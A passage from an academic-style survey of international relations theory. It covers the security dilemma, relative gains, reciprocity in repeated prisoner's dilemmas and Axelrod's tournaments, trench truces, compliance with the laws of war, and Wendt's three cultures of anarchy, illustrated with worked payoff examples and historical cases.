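To show how fear alone can defeat cooperation, Jervis uses a story of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which makes a poorer meal. With two hunters, the payoffs might be:

| | B waits for the stag | B chases a rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits for the stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A chases a rabbit** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

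In the stag hunt, A gets 4 by staying with a partner who stays and only 3 by deserting him. Both hunters want the stag most, and both know it. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting even if the other cooperates.

Suppose, though, that A thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that B will stay. Waiting for the stag is then worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average. Chasing a rabbit is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, so A leaves. If B has the same doubt, B leaves too, and they get 2 each. If *p* is the chance that B stays, A should wait only if 4*p* is more than 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above two-thirds.

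Larger groups need much more trust. If each of ten hunters is 95 per cent reliable, the chance that the other nine all stay is about 63 per cent, so with these payoffs a sensible hunter goes after the rabbit.

How much a hunter loses if his partner deserts him matters as much as how far he trusts that partner. If the deserted hunter has some bread and gets 1 instead of 0, he needs to be only 50 per cent sure of his partner, so 60 per cent is enough. If he would starve, which we count as −4, he needs to be about 86 per cent sure. States that can survive being cheated can likewise wait and see. Jervis considers this one of the main reasons why life among states is less nasty than in Hobbes's state of nature. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be fairly relaxed about disturbances on the Continent because the sea protected it. Austria, with strong powers all around it, claimed a right to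 supervise the politics of the Italian states.

Governments may also overlook the option of cooperating. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither country would build one and both would save the money.

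Jervis thinks that inspections help, as does splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side can lose much before it finds out whether the other is cheating. But unlike the hunters in the stag hunt, states change governments, and a government that sincerely wants peace cannot bind its successors, who may want something else.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argues that the strength of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state can offset a neighbour's new forces with a smaller addition to its own. The neighbour can respond with an even smaller addition, and the arms race dies down. In a crisis, both can wait because neither gains by striking first.

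It also matters whether states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. A fortress cannot march on a neighbour's capital. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder for an invader to bring in supplies by train, and harder for Russia to invade anyone else. Together, the two conditions produce four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
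|---|---|---|
| **Weapons for each look alike** | Peaceful states have to act like aggressors, and crises easily become wars | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often all be safe |
| **Weapons for each look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but an aggressor may still win | Peaceful states are safe, and an aggressor's weapons give it away |

Jervis thinks most of history has been closest to the world in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Jervis accepts such cases but replies that others are fairly clear. For example, most delegates at the disarmament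 conferences between the world wars agreed that heavy mobile guns were especially useful to an attacker.

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". A system that shields cities from missiles counts as offensive, because a state that need not fear retaliation is free to attack. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit such systems.

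Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects this approach. He argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. The Washington naval agreements of 1922 are a useful test. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Together, these terms made it hard for either country to attack the other at home. The agreements limited the number of battleships for about a decade, though competition in cruisers continued. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. Rosato's "almost invariably" seems too strong for the 1920s, but the agreements did not give either country lasting security.

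### Europe in 1914

Jervis's closest example of the most dangerous world is Europe before the First World War. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded most leaders that attacking would win the next war too. Germany, with France on one side and Russia on the other, planned to defeat France first and then turn east. The plan left Germany very little time once Russia began to prepare. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914, Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, and German troops entered Belgium on their way to France on 4 August.

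The leaders were wrong about the weapons, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders an enormous advantage. Jervis argues that if governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. The same technology would then have put them in the safest of the four worlds.

Historians doubt that fear and misjudgement explain so much. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted to expand and used the crisis to do so. If he was right, Germany was not one of the peaceful states that the security dilemma is about. Other evidence suggests a different kind of fear. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted a war before Russia finished rearming, which he expected within a few years. Long before the crisis, he had warned the Kaiser that such a war would be lengthy and exhausting, so he at least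 did not share the illusion of an easy victory. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), holds several governments partly responsible.

Jervis admits that his theory does not easily explain how the same powers avoided war in earlier crises. The security dilemma seems to account well for the speed of events in the last week of July, but it is much worse at explaining why Austria and Germany chose to risk war in the first place.

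### Who gains more?

Even a partner that keeps every promise may become dangerous if the agreement makes it stronger. Joseph Grieco, a realist, argued in 1988 that states therefore care about *relative gains*, or who gains more, as well as their own gain. He wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds falling behind.

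Suppose a trade agreement would bring state A a gain of 4 and state B a gain of 10, and let k measure how much A minds gaining less than B. If k is 0.5, the agreement is worth 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 to A, which signs it. If k is 1, it is worth 4 − 6 = −2, and A turns down an agreement that would have made it richer. Grieco expected k to be higher between rivals than between allies. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China, although American companies lost business as a result.

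Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the problem shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. Suppose A also competes with C and D, which are outside the agreement. By signing, A falls 6 behind B but moves 4 ahead of both C and D, a net gain of 2 if A cares equally about all three. Snidal's reply is strong for most trade among nearly two hundred states, but it does little to weaken Grieco's argument about two leading powers that mainly worry about each other.

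Robert Powell replied the same year that A minds B's larger gain only if B can later use it to take something from A by force. When war would do B little harm, B may be able to do so, and A has good reason to refuse the deal. When war would be ruinous, B's lead is of little military use and A may as well take its 4. The Netherlands does not now worry that Germany may gain more from their trade, though in 1938 it would have had reason to. If Powell is right, anarchy alone does not make states care about relative gains, since states lived under anarchy in 1938 as they do now.

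### Arming less, and proving it

Charles Glaser, a realist, argued in the mid-1990s that states which rely on themselves do not have to compete, contrary to what realists have often assumed. A state in a self-help system should choose whatever makes it safest, and sometimes that is fewer weapons, because it might lose an arms race, or get ahead and frighten its neighbour into attacking. Restraint is the better choice if defence is easy, so that being cheated does little harm, and if the neighbour is probably frightened rather than greedy. Otherwise it can be disastrous. Jervis thinks that Britain conciliated Hitler partly because its leaders were so anxious to avoid another needless war that they mistook an aggressor for an insecure state with limited grievances.

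Much then depends on whether a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful. Andrew Kydd uses game theory to argue that it can, by making a gesture that would hurt an aggressor more than being trusted would help it. Suppose any state gains 3 from being trusted. A peaceful state loses 1 by withdrawing its tanks from the border, but a state planning an invasion loses 5, because it needs the tanks. Only the peaceful state gains more than it loses, so the withdrawal is good evidence of its intentions. If an aggressor lost only 2 by making a gesture, the gesture would prove nothing, since the aggressor would make it too.

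In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe. The Soviet Union would have needed these forces for a surprise attack on the West, so the announcement helped to persuade Western governments, correctly, that he did not intend one. But they could not infer from it what a government in Moscow would want in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Kydd's argument is therefore a better reply to Mearsheimer's claim about present intentions than to his worry about future ones.

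### Is anarchy only international?

In 1991, Helen Milner argued that realists use "anarchy" in more than one sense, including disorder and the lack of a government, and draw too sharp a line between politics among states and politics inside them. Many countries also have a lot of disorder, and the lack of a government is a matter of degree, because some governments control little of their own territory. She also thought that the emphasis on anarchy distracted scholars from how much states depend on one another.

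Waltz pointed out that the bloodiest wars of the century after Napoleon took place inside countries, including the Taiping Rebellion in China, which may have killed 20 million people. For him, domestic and international politics differed in how they were organised, because citizens have a government that is supposed to deal with violence, while states have no such government above them.

That answers the point about disorder, but Milner is right that domestic and international politics differ by degree. A villager in a collapsed state may have nobody to call for protection, while members of the European Union accept the rulings of a common court. Waltz's distinction between hierarchy and anarchy is clear enough when comparing politics within France to relations between Russia and Ukraine, but it is a poor guide to the cases in between.

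### Where realists and Bull disagree

Bull accepted much of what realists say about power and self-help, and he differed from Waltz partly in emphasis. Waltz said his theory explained only a few large matters, such as why balances of power recur. He did not try to explain why post crosses borders or why police leave embassies alone, the kinds of order that interested Bull.

Waltz and Bull disagree about what would happen if power stayed the same and shared rules disappeared. Waltz would expect the main patterns to continue, while Bull would expect much more violence and much less trust. Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War supports Bull on this point, because Soviet prisoners fared much worse than British and American ones. Relative strength does not explain the difference, since the Soviet Union was also a formidable power and also held German prisoners.

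The survival of weak states is harder to interpret. Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. Bull's followers can argue that the coalition was defending the rule against conquest, and many of the governments in it said so. Realists can argue that the United States was keeping a hostile state from controlling too much of the world's oil. Both motives were probably present. A poor country with no oil and no powerful allies would be a better test of the rule, but such a country may also go unconquered because other states have little to gain from taking it.

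## Cooperation through reciprocity and expected future dealings

States that rely on self-help still have a reason to keep promises they would gain by breaking, because they may need the same partners later. Hobbes gave an early version of this argument in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, where he answers an imaginary opponent called the Fool.

Hobbes's Fool accepts that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and that breaking one is called injustice, but he asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes replies that in a state of war nobody can survive by his own strength or wit without allies. A man who breaks a covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Others will let him join them only by mistake, which he cannot count on. He may be lucky and gain from the breach, but Hobbes thinks it was still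 a foolish risk.

This argument doesn't need a ruler, but Hobbes applies it only when the other party has already performed or some power could force performance. E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* is too generous in taking the passage to show that Hobbes saw ample room for cooperation under anarchy, including among states. Somebody has to perform first, and Hobbes gives nobody a reason to. But the argument does apply to a state that has got its own prisoners back and must decide whether to release the enemy's.

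The reply also depends on others finding out about the breach and on the man who committed it needing them. A man who cheats in secret keeps his allies, and a state that can defend itself alone can do without allies.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists have worked out how much the future has to matter for players to cooperate. They call the four payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma T, R, P and S. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. With the payoffs used earlier, T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0.

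Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This fraction, the discount factor, measures the shadow of the future. It is low if the players are impatient or if their dealings may soon end. A government that cares about next year as much as this one, but sees a 20 per cent chance each year that the relationship will end, has a discount factor of 0.8.

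Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*. Defecting brings 5 instead of 3 in the current round, a gain of 2. In every later round it brings 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. Seen from today, all those later losses together are worth 2δ/(1 − δ), which equals the gain of 2 when δ is 0.5. Cooperation therefore pays if

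δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

*Tit for tat* is a milder strategy. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. A player who defects against it can restore cooperation by cooperating for one round while tit for tat retaliates. That player gains 2 in the first round, but gets 0 instead of 3 in the next. The loss of 3 outweighs the gain only if 3δ is at least 2, so the discount factor must also satisfy

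δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

States must care more about the future to keep cooperating when the punishment for cheating is shorter. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives spy satellites as an example of reciprocity. Two states may leave each other's satellites alone because each knows that if it shot one down, the other would do the same.

Meeting these thresholds doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each player expects the other always to defect, defecting is the best reply however much they care about the future. The folk theorem, a group of results about repeated games, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, including very unequal patterns. Order is therefore possible without a ruler, but it may not occur or be fair.

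### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated game. The first tournament had 14 entries. Each played 200 moves against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. The winner was tit for tat, which the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport had entered.

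Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament, which attracted 62 entries. This time the players did not know how long a match would last, so they could not plan to defect on the final move. Tit for tat won again. It never outscored an opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than the other side. Axelrod attributed its success to being "nice" (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving, simple, and not designed to outscore its opponent.

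Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which can break out of a cycle of retaliation, won 31 per cent. The competition also suited tit for tat, because many people had designed their entries with the first tournament's result in mind and the programs cooperated 75 per cent of the time on average. When Knight and colleagues added more than 200 later strategies, Borufsen's program did best of the original entries but came only sixteenth. Most of the leaders were strategies that computers had developed by trial and error.

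Tit for tat also copes badly with mistakes, which game theorists call noise. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and another accident may leave both defecting. In the long run, rare mistakes bring their average down to 2.25, the same as if both chose every move by tossing a coin. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, cooperation fell to 65 per cent and tit for tat finished outside the top ten.

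A sensible player lets some offences pass. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation, but didn't fire back. A player that forgives everything invites others to exploit it, so "generous" versions of tit for tat forgive only some of the time.

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can use a strategy that ties the other's score to its own. For example, an extortioner can ensure that its average winnings above the punishment payoff of 1 are three times its opponent's. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it about 1.9 points a round while the extortioner gets about 3.7. A player who thinks only of its own score will accept this, since 1.9 is better than 1. But two extortioners who meet get only 1 each, and a victim can refuse to cooperate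 in the hope of fairer treatment. When Knight and colleagues added strategies from this mathematical family to Axelrod's field, most did not finish near the top, and the one that won was a generous version.

### What people do in the laboratory

Programs can show which strategies do well, but not which ones people choose. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices for money. After each round, a random draw with odds known to everyone decided whether the pair would play another. The chance of another round served as the discount factor. When a game ended, most people started a new one with a different partner.

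The table gives the percentage of people who cooperated in the opening round of a game:

| The chance of another round was | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low for cooperation to pay, even under grim trigger | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| High enough for cooperation to pay with a partner who plays grim trigger | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| High enough for it to pay even if the partner is equally likely to defect always | 54 | 56 | 63 |

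(The last row is a subset of the one above it.)

The theory predicts fairly well when cooperation will fail. Beginners often cooperated even when it didn't benefit them, but most learned to stop. The theory is much worse at predicting when cooperation will succeed, since about half the players still defected when cooperation could have benefited them.

The last row helps to explain why. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who is sure that the partner plays grim trigger needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to make cooperation worthwhile. If the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, the player needs at least 0.6, because cooperating now risks the sucker's payoff. The size of the possible loss makes a large difference. In one experiment with a 0.875 chance of another round, 86 per cent of people cooperated at the start of the seventh game. In another with the same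 chance, a player who cooperated with a defector lost about ten times as much, and only about a third cooperated. Like Jervis's hunters, people cooperated more readily when they had less to lose if their partner defected.

These players recognisably practised reciprocity, though mostly with their own small winnings at stake rather than the fate of a country. The strategies of always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat accounted for most of their play.

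### Many states, and what institutions do for them

Kenneth Oye, who edited the collection *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986), identified three conditions that affect whether states cooperate. The first two, payoffs and the shadow of the future, appear in the formulas above, and governments can alter both. Replacing tanks with fortifications, for example, reduces what a state could gain by breaking a border agreement. Dividing a treaty into yearly steps gives each side a reason to complete this year's step so that the other will complete next year's.

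Oye's remaining condition is the number of parties. It is harder to tell who cheated among a hundred states than between two, each state would rather leave the punishing to others, and punishment may hurt states that did not cheat. For example, a country that retaliates against its neighbour's pollution by polluting more harms everyone. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, deals with this by restricting trade in the relevant chemicals with countries that stay out. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, also emphasises that cooperation in large groups depends on who deals with whom, what they know about one another, and which rewards and punishments they can use.

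Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states create international institutions largely to reduce such difficulties. An institution in his sense can be an organisation or a set of agreed rules. Even without power over its members, it can define cheating, collect information about who has cheated, and make the next agreement easier to negotiate because the meetings and procedures already exist. Under the New START treaty, for instance, Russia and the United States could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. For about nine years, until inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, neither government had to rely only on satellites and spies. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Keohane's argument explains why self-interested states might want rules without relying on Bull's assumption that they feel bound by them.

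In a 1986 article, Keohane distinguished two kinds of reciprocity. Under *specific* reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of roughly equal value, as when Britain and Russia each expelled 23 diplomats in 2018. Under *diffuse* reciprocity, a state follows generally accepted standards and expects to benefit from the group's good conduct over time, without keeping an exact account. For example, members of the World Trade Organization must normally extend a tariff cut for one member to all the others.

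Specific reciprocity protects better against cheats, but it can turn a mistake into a feud. Diffuse reciprocity avoids haggling over every favour, but a state can more easily take the benefits and give little back. Keohane thought that successful specific exchanges could lead to diffuse reciprocity as states came to trust one another. Many personal friendships develop in much the same way.

### Holding out for better terms

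Fearon objects that theorists had concentrated on cheating and neglected the bargaining that comes before an agreement. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce but may be harder to reach. France and the United States, for example, may both want a trade deal, but each wants the other to make the last concession. The longer they expect the deal to last, the more each stands to gain from better terms, and the more reason each has to wait for the other to give in.

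Suppose, in his model, that the better terms are worth 20 per cent more to a state than the worse ones, and that both governments discount the future by 10 per cent a year. If neither concedes at once, they take one year on average to agree, and the chance that they agree within the first year is about 63 per cent. If they discount the future by only 5 per cent a year, the average wait doubles to two years, and that chance falls to about 39 per cent. The model exaggerates the difficulty because it allows only two possible deals. Real negotiators can often split the difference, though not always promptly. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired.

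The side that would suffer less without an agreement can wait longer, so it tends to get the better terms. A weak state may also keep a lopsided agreement because having none would be worse. Reciprocity can therefore produce order between unequal states, but it does not guarantee the weaker one equal treatment.

Fearon cites studies of trade and monetary talks in which governments worried much more about who would concede than about who would cheat. But he notes that governments seldom negotiate seriously if they expect cheating to ruin the agreement, so studies of serious negotiations will include too few cases in which the fear of cheating mattered. Drezner (2000) found the opposite in economic sanctions imposed by groups of states, which failed mainly because firms evaded them and governments backslid, not because the governments could not agree on terms. One would expect this of sanctions,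 because every country that stops trading creates an opportunity for those that continue.

### Truces in the trenches

Soldiers on the Western Front often kept truces with the enemy units facing them. The British sociologist Tony Ashworth documented these truces from letters, diaries and unit histories, and Axelrod used Ashworth's work as his main historical example of reciprocity. The same small units faced each other for weeks at a time. They could have shelled the roads that brought up the enemy's food, but then the enemy would have shelled theirs, so in many places neither did. Artillery crews fired at the same spot at the same hour each day, which satisfied their generals and let the other side take cover. Ashworth estimated that British divisions kept such truces on about a third of their tours in the trenches.

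The soldiers backed up these truces with threats. Snipers fired repeatedly at one point on a wall to show what they could do to a man, and a unit that lost someone might retaliate two or three times over. They also had ways to deal with unintended violations. In one British account, a German shell landed among men who had been standing about in the open, and a German climbed up and called out an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery".

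Commanders ended many of the truces by ordering frequent raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers told to shoot could easily miss on purpose, but commanders could check that a raid had happened by asking for prisoners. The truces show that reciprocity can restrain enemies who share no ruler, and that a third party can end this restraint by forcing them to attack.

Axelrod treats the trenches as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The statistician Andrew Gelman objects that there may have been no dilemma, because a soldier who fired often gained little and exposed himself to return fire. If so, holding fire was the safer choice even on a single day. Gelman's point is persuasive about ordinary riflemen, but less so about gunners well behind the line, who ran less risk by firing. The apologies and displays of marksmanship also suggest that soldiers thought the quiet would last only while the other side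 expected retaliation.

### The laws of war

Morrow and Jo (2006) assembled data on how warring states treated each other in the twentieth century, covering nine issues such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. Each case records how one side treated one enemy on one issue. Researchers scored how serious and how frequent that side's violations were.

Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, found full compliance in 41 per cent of the 947 cases with direct evidence, high compliance in 32 per cent, low compliance in 21 per cent and none in 6 per cent. The two sides usually behaved alike. They were on exactly the same level in 54 per cent of cases, compared with about a third expected by chance if their behaviour had been unrelated. They were no more than one level apart in over 90 per cent of cases, though with only four levels, roughly three-quarters would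 have been that close by chance.

Both sides may behave alike for other reasons, such as a desperate war that brutalises both armies. Morrow controlled for the intensity of the fighting, the issue at stake and the type of government, and still found that the sides tended to respond to each other's violations. The response was between 28 and 162 per cent stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Treaties may have this effect because each side then knows what the other will count as a violation. Some treaties are also reciprocal in form. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) points out that certain rules apply only between parties with the same commitments, or let one side suspend them if the other breaks them.

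Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) found that ratification alone was associated with better conduct only in democracies. Relative power made surprisingly little difference. Stronger states committed somewhat more violations, but this tendency almost disappeared when both sides had ratified the treaty. That is encouraging for weaker states, though all the parties studied could at least fight back.

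Compliance with the laws of war was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes this partly to noise. Soldiers can use poison gas only if their commanders issue it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian, so the victim's government can't easily tell one soldier's crime from a policy. Armies tended to answer violations with violations, but often not on the same scale, so this was not strict tit for tat. The data cannot show how often reciprocity prevented crimes, because two armies that behave well may be afraid of retaliation or may just be well disciplined.

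*Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book in The New Rambler, offers the German treatment of prisoners in the Second World War as a clear illustration of reciprocity, saying that the Soviet Union had shown no willingness to observe the rules. This is a bad example. In July 1941 the Soviet government offered through Sweden to observe the older Hague rules if Germany did too, but the Nazis did not want a reciprocal arrangement with the Soviet Union and turned the offer down.

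### Where reciprocity fails

A state that cheats goes unpunished until others discover the violation. If that takes *k* rounds, the cheat collects 5 instead of 3 in each of them, and grim trigger deters it only if the discount factor δ raised to the power *k* is at least 0.5. The discount factor therefore has to be at least about 0.87 if discovery takes five rounds, and 0.93 if it takes ten. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in the world. The convention has never had inspectors, and Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

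Reciprocity also weakens when one side expects the dealings to end. If both players know which round is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so both defect. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then brings no later reward, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. In practice people don't carry the reasoning that far, but Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation typically collapses near a known end. States rarely know that they are in a last round, though a government that is losing a war or about to fall may think so. As coalition forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Iraq's leaders apparently underestimated how long they would have to deal with Kuwait afterwards. Iraq finished paying $52.4 billion in compensation for the invasion in 2022.

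Reciprocity fails most seriously in the case the Fool had in mind, where breaking faith puts a man beyond everyone else's power. The Fool's example is a man who gains a kingdom this way. Hobbes answers that a rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed, and that if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way. This is a good reason to hold back when the odds are poor, but a much weaker one for a man who is almost certain to win and to keep what he wins.

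The repeated game has the same gap. Suppose that a successful surprise attack would leave the victim unable to resist, so that the attacker could take 4 points in every later round instead of the 3 it would get from cooperating. No discount factor can then make cooperation the better choice, and an attacker who cares more about the future has more reason to strike, because it values those later gains more.

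Other states may still punish an attack that the victim cannot. In September 1938 Hitler agreed at Munich to take only the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, but in March 1939 he occupied Prague. The Czechs had lost their frontier defences under the agreement and did not fight. The occupation convinced Britain and France, which had also signed the agreement, that another one with Hitler would be worthless. They promised to defend Poland, and declared war on Germany when it invaded in September.

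## Three cultures of anarchy

Alexander Wendt thinks that past dealings between two governments partly determine what each wants from the other and how much each fears the other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, nothing that happens between the players changes their payoffs. In Wendt's phrase, anarchy is what states make of it. Some states without a common government fight and others live in peace, and predicting which will happen requires knowing what they have come to expect of one another.

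In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt observes that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. A realist may reply that the United States has a quarrel with North Korea but not with Britain. Wendt would agree, but he wants to explain how states come to have such quarrels.

### A first meeting

In 1992 Wendt imagined two parties who meet for the first time. Both want to survive and have some strength, but neither wants conquest. One of them makes a gesture, such as advancing, retreating or laying down its weapons. The other has to guess what this means, partly by asking what it would mean by the same gesture. It then responds, and the first party has to interpret the response. Each exchange makes their expectations a little firmer. If one side keeps behaving like a predator, the other learns to be armed and suspicious, which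 gives the first side something to fear.

Many realists would advise both parties to assume the worst from the start, because a mistake could be fatal. Wendt answers that fatal mistakes are possible inside a country too, and that people could not live together if they acted on the worst possibility instead of the most likely one. His example is contact with an alien civilisation. If the aliens arrived in a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, people would treat them as a threat. If they came in one ship and seemed to say they came in peace, people would stay alert but probably try to reassure them.

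This is a good reply to the claim that anarchy makes fear automatic, but it uses an easy example. Visitors able to cross interstellar space could presumably defeat humanity whatever it assumed about them, so preparing for the worst would achieve little. Trust is harder when the two sides are evenly matched and whoever strikes first will win.

Wendt also concedes that a single aggressor can force a hundred peaceful states to arm. He thinks that if it appears after the others have learned to trust one another, they may defend its first victim together, but if it appears earlier, each will have to look after itself. In either case, he blames the aggressor for the competition and says that anarchy only permits it.

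E-IR's *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'* reports Inayatullah and Blaney's objection that each side comes to a first meeting with images of itself and of foreigners, drawn from its own myths, texts and traditions. Wendt's book largely accepts this. It describes the conquistadors as acting on ideas from home, and suggests that the encounter would have gone very differently if they had arrived with a rule against interference, like the one in *Star Trek*. That supports his claim that anarchy did not dictate the conquest. But it also means that gestures and responses explained little of what happened in Mexico, because the ideas that mattered most predated the meeting.

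### Enemies, rivals and friends

By a *culture* of anarchy, Wendt means the shared ideas that tell states what role to expect of one another. He describes three.

In a *Hobbesian* culture, states cast each other in the role of enemy. An enemy does not recognize the other side's right to exist, and only its own weakness limits its violence. The security dilemma is most severe in this culture, weak states disappear, and states can seldom remain neutral. Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, most of them presumably very small, compared with about 200 today.

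In a *Lockean* culture, states take the role of rivals. They accept each other's right to exist and to hold some territory, but not a right to be free from attack. They may fight deadly wars over a province, but the loser normally survives as a state. Wendt thinks this culture has prevailed in the modern states system for about three centuries. He also thinks Waltz's theory describes this culture, since Waltz compares states to firms in a market, and firms do not usually kill one another.

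In a *Kantian* culture, states take the role of friends. Friends settle their disputes without war or the threat of war, and they help one another if an outsider attacks. They expect the relationship to last, whereas allies may do both for a time but plan for the possibility that war between them could become an option again. The United States and Canada have quarrelled over fishing, trade and the environment, but when Wendt wrote, the US government did not consider using force to get its way.

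Shared ideas need not make states cooperate. Two governments that both regard war between them as natural and glorious share a culture as much as two friends do. Bull, by contrast, associated common rules with the change from a system to a society. Wendt concludes from this difference that if enmity came only from weapons and fear, it could end fairly quickly when those changed, but it will be much harder to end if states have built their idea of themselves around having an enemy.

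### Bull's three traditions

Bull also used the names "Hobbesian" and "Kantian", with "Grotian" for the third, but with different meanings. His Hobbesian tradition stresses the struggle for power among states, his Grotian tradition their cooperation under common rules, and his Kantian tradition the loyalties and conflicts that cross borders. He thought the modern system contained all three elements at once, although one might be stronger at a particular time or place. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union competed for power, kept embassies in each other's capitals, and each had sympathisers inside the other's camp.

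Wendt adapted his labels from Martin Wight and the English School, but intended them only as metaphors. He treats his cultures as alternatives and asks which role dominates in a whole system or a region. His scheme differs most from Bull's in its use of "Kantian". Bull's Kantians look beyond states to a community of all human beings, whereas Wendt's Kantian culture consists of states that have become friends. Bull's scheme better describes a mixed relationship such as the Cold War, while Wendt's is more useful for comparing regions or centuries.

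### Three reasons to comply

States may play a role because others force them to, because it serves their interests, or because they believe it is right. Wendt treats these reasons as degrees to which a state has absorbed a culture. Any of the three reasons can support any of the three roles, which gives nine cases. Most of the examples in the table come from his book.

| | Enemy | Rival | Friend |
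|---|---|---|---|
| **Force** | Peaceful states fight an all-out war because Napoleon or Hitler leaves them no choice | Iraq gives up Kuwait in 1991 after losing a war | A state that would like to attack holds back because a nuclear war would destroy it |
| **Interest** | A state conquers its neighbour because it expects an enemy to do so otherwise | A prince leaves his neighbour's religion alone because a clear rule avoids costly quarrels | A state defends its partners for as long as this brings more than it costs |
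| **Belief in legitimacy** | A government values war for its own sake and needs an enemy to fight | The United States leaves the Bahamas alone | A state regards an attack on its friend as an attack on itself |

The Bahamas are Wendt's best example. Probably no state could stop the United States from conquering them, but Wendt doubts that anyone in Washington has ever calculated whether conquest would be worthwhile. The United States was once willing to bear the burdens of conquering Native Americans. He concludes that it has since accepted the rule of sovereignty so fully that it no longer considers taking the Bahamas.

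This is hard to distinguish from a calculation so easy that nobody bothers to make it. A better test would be a territory that a powerful government badly wants, such as Greenland. In January 2026 President Trump said that he would not take it by force, but force had been one of the options, even though Denmark is an ally.

### Do recognised states survive?

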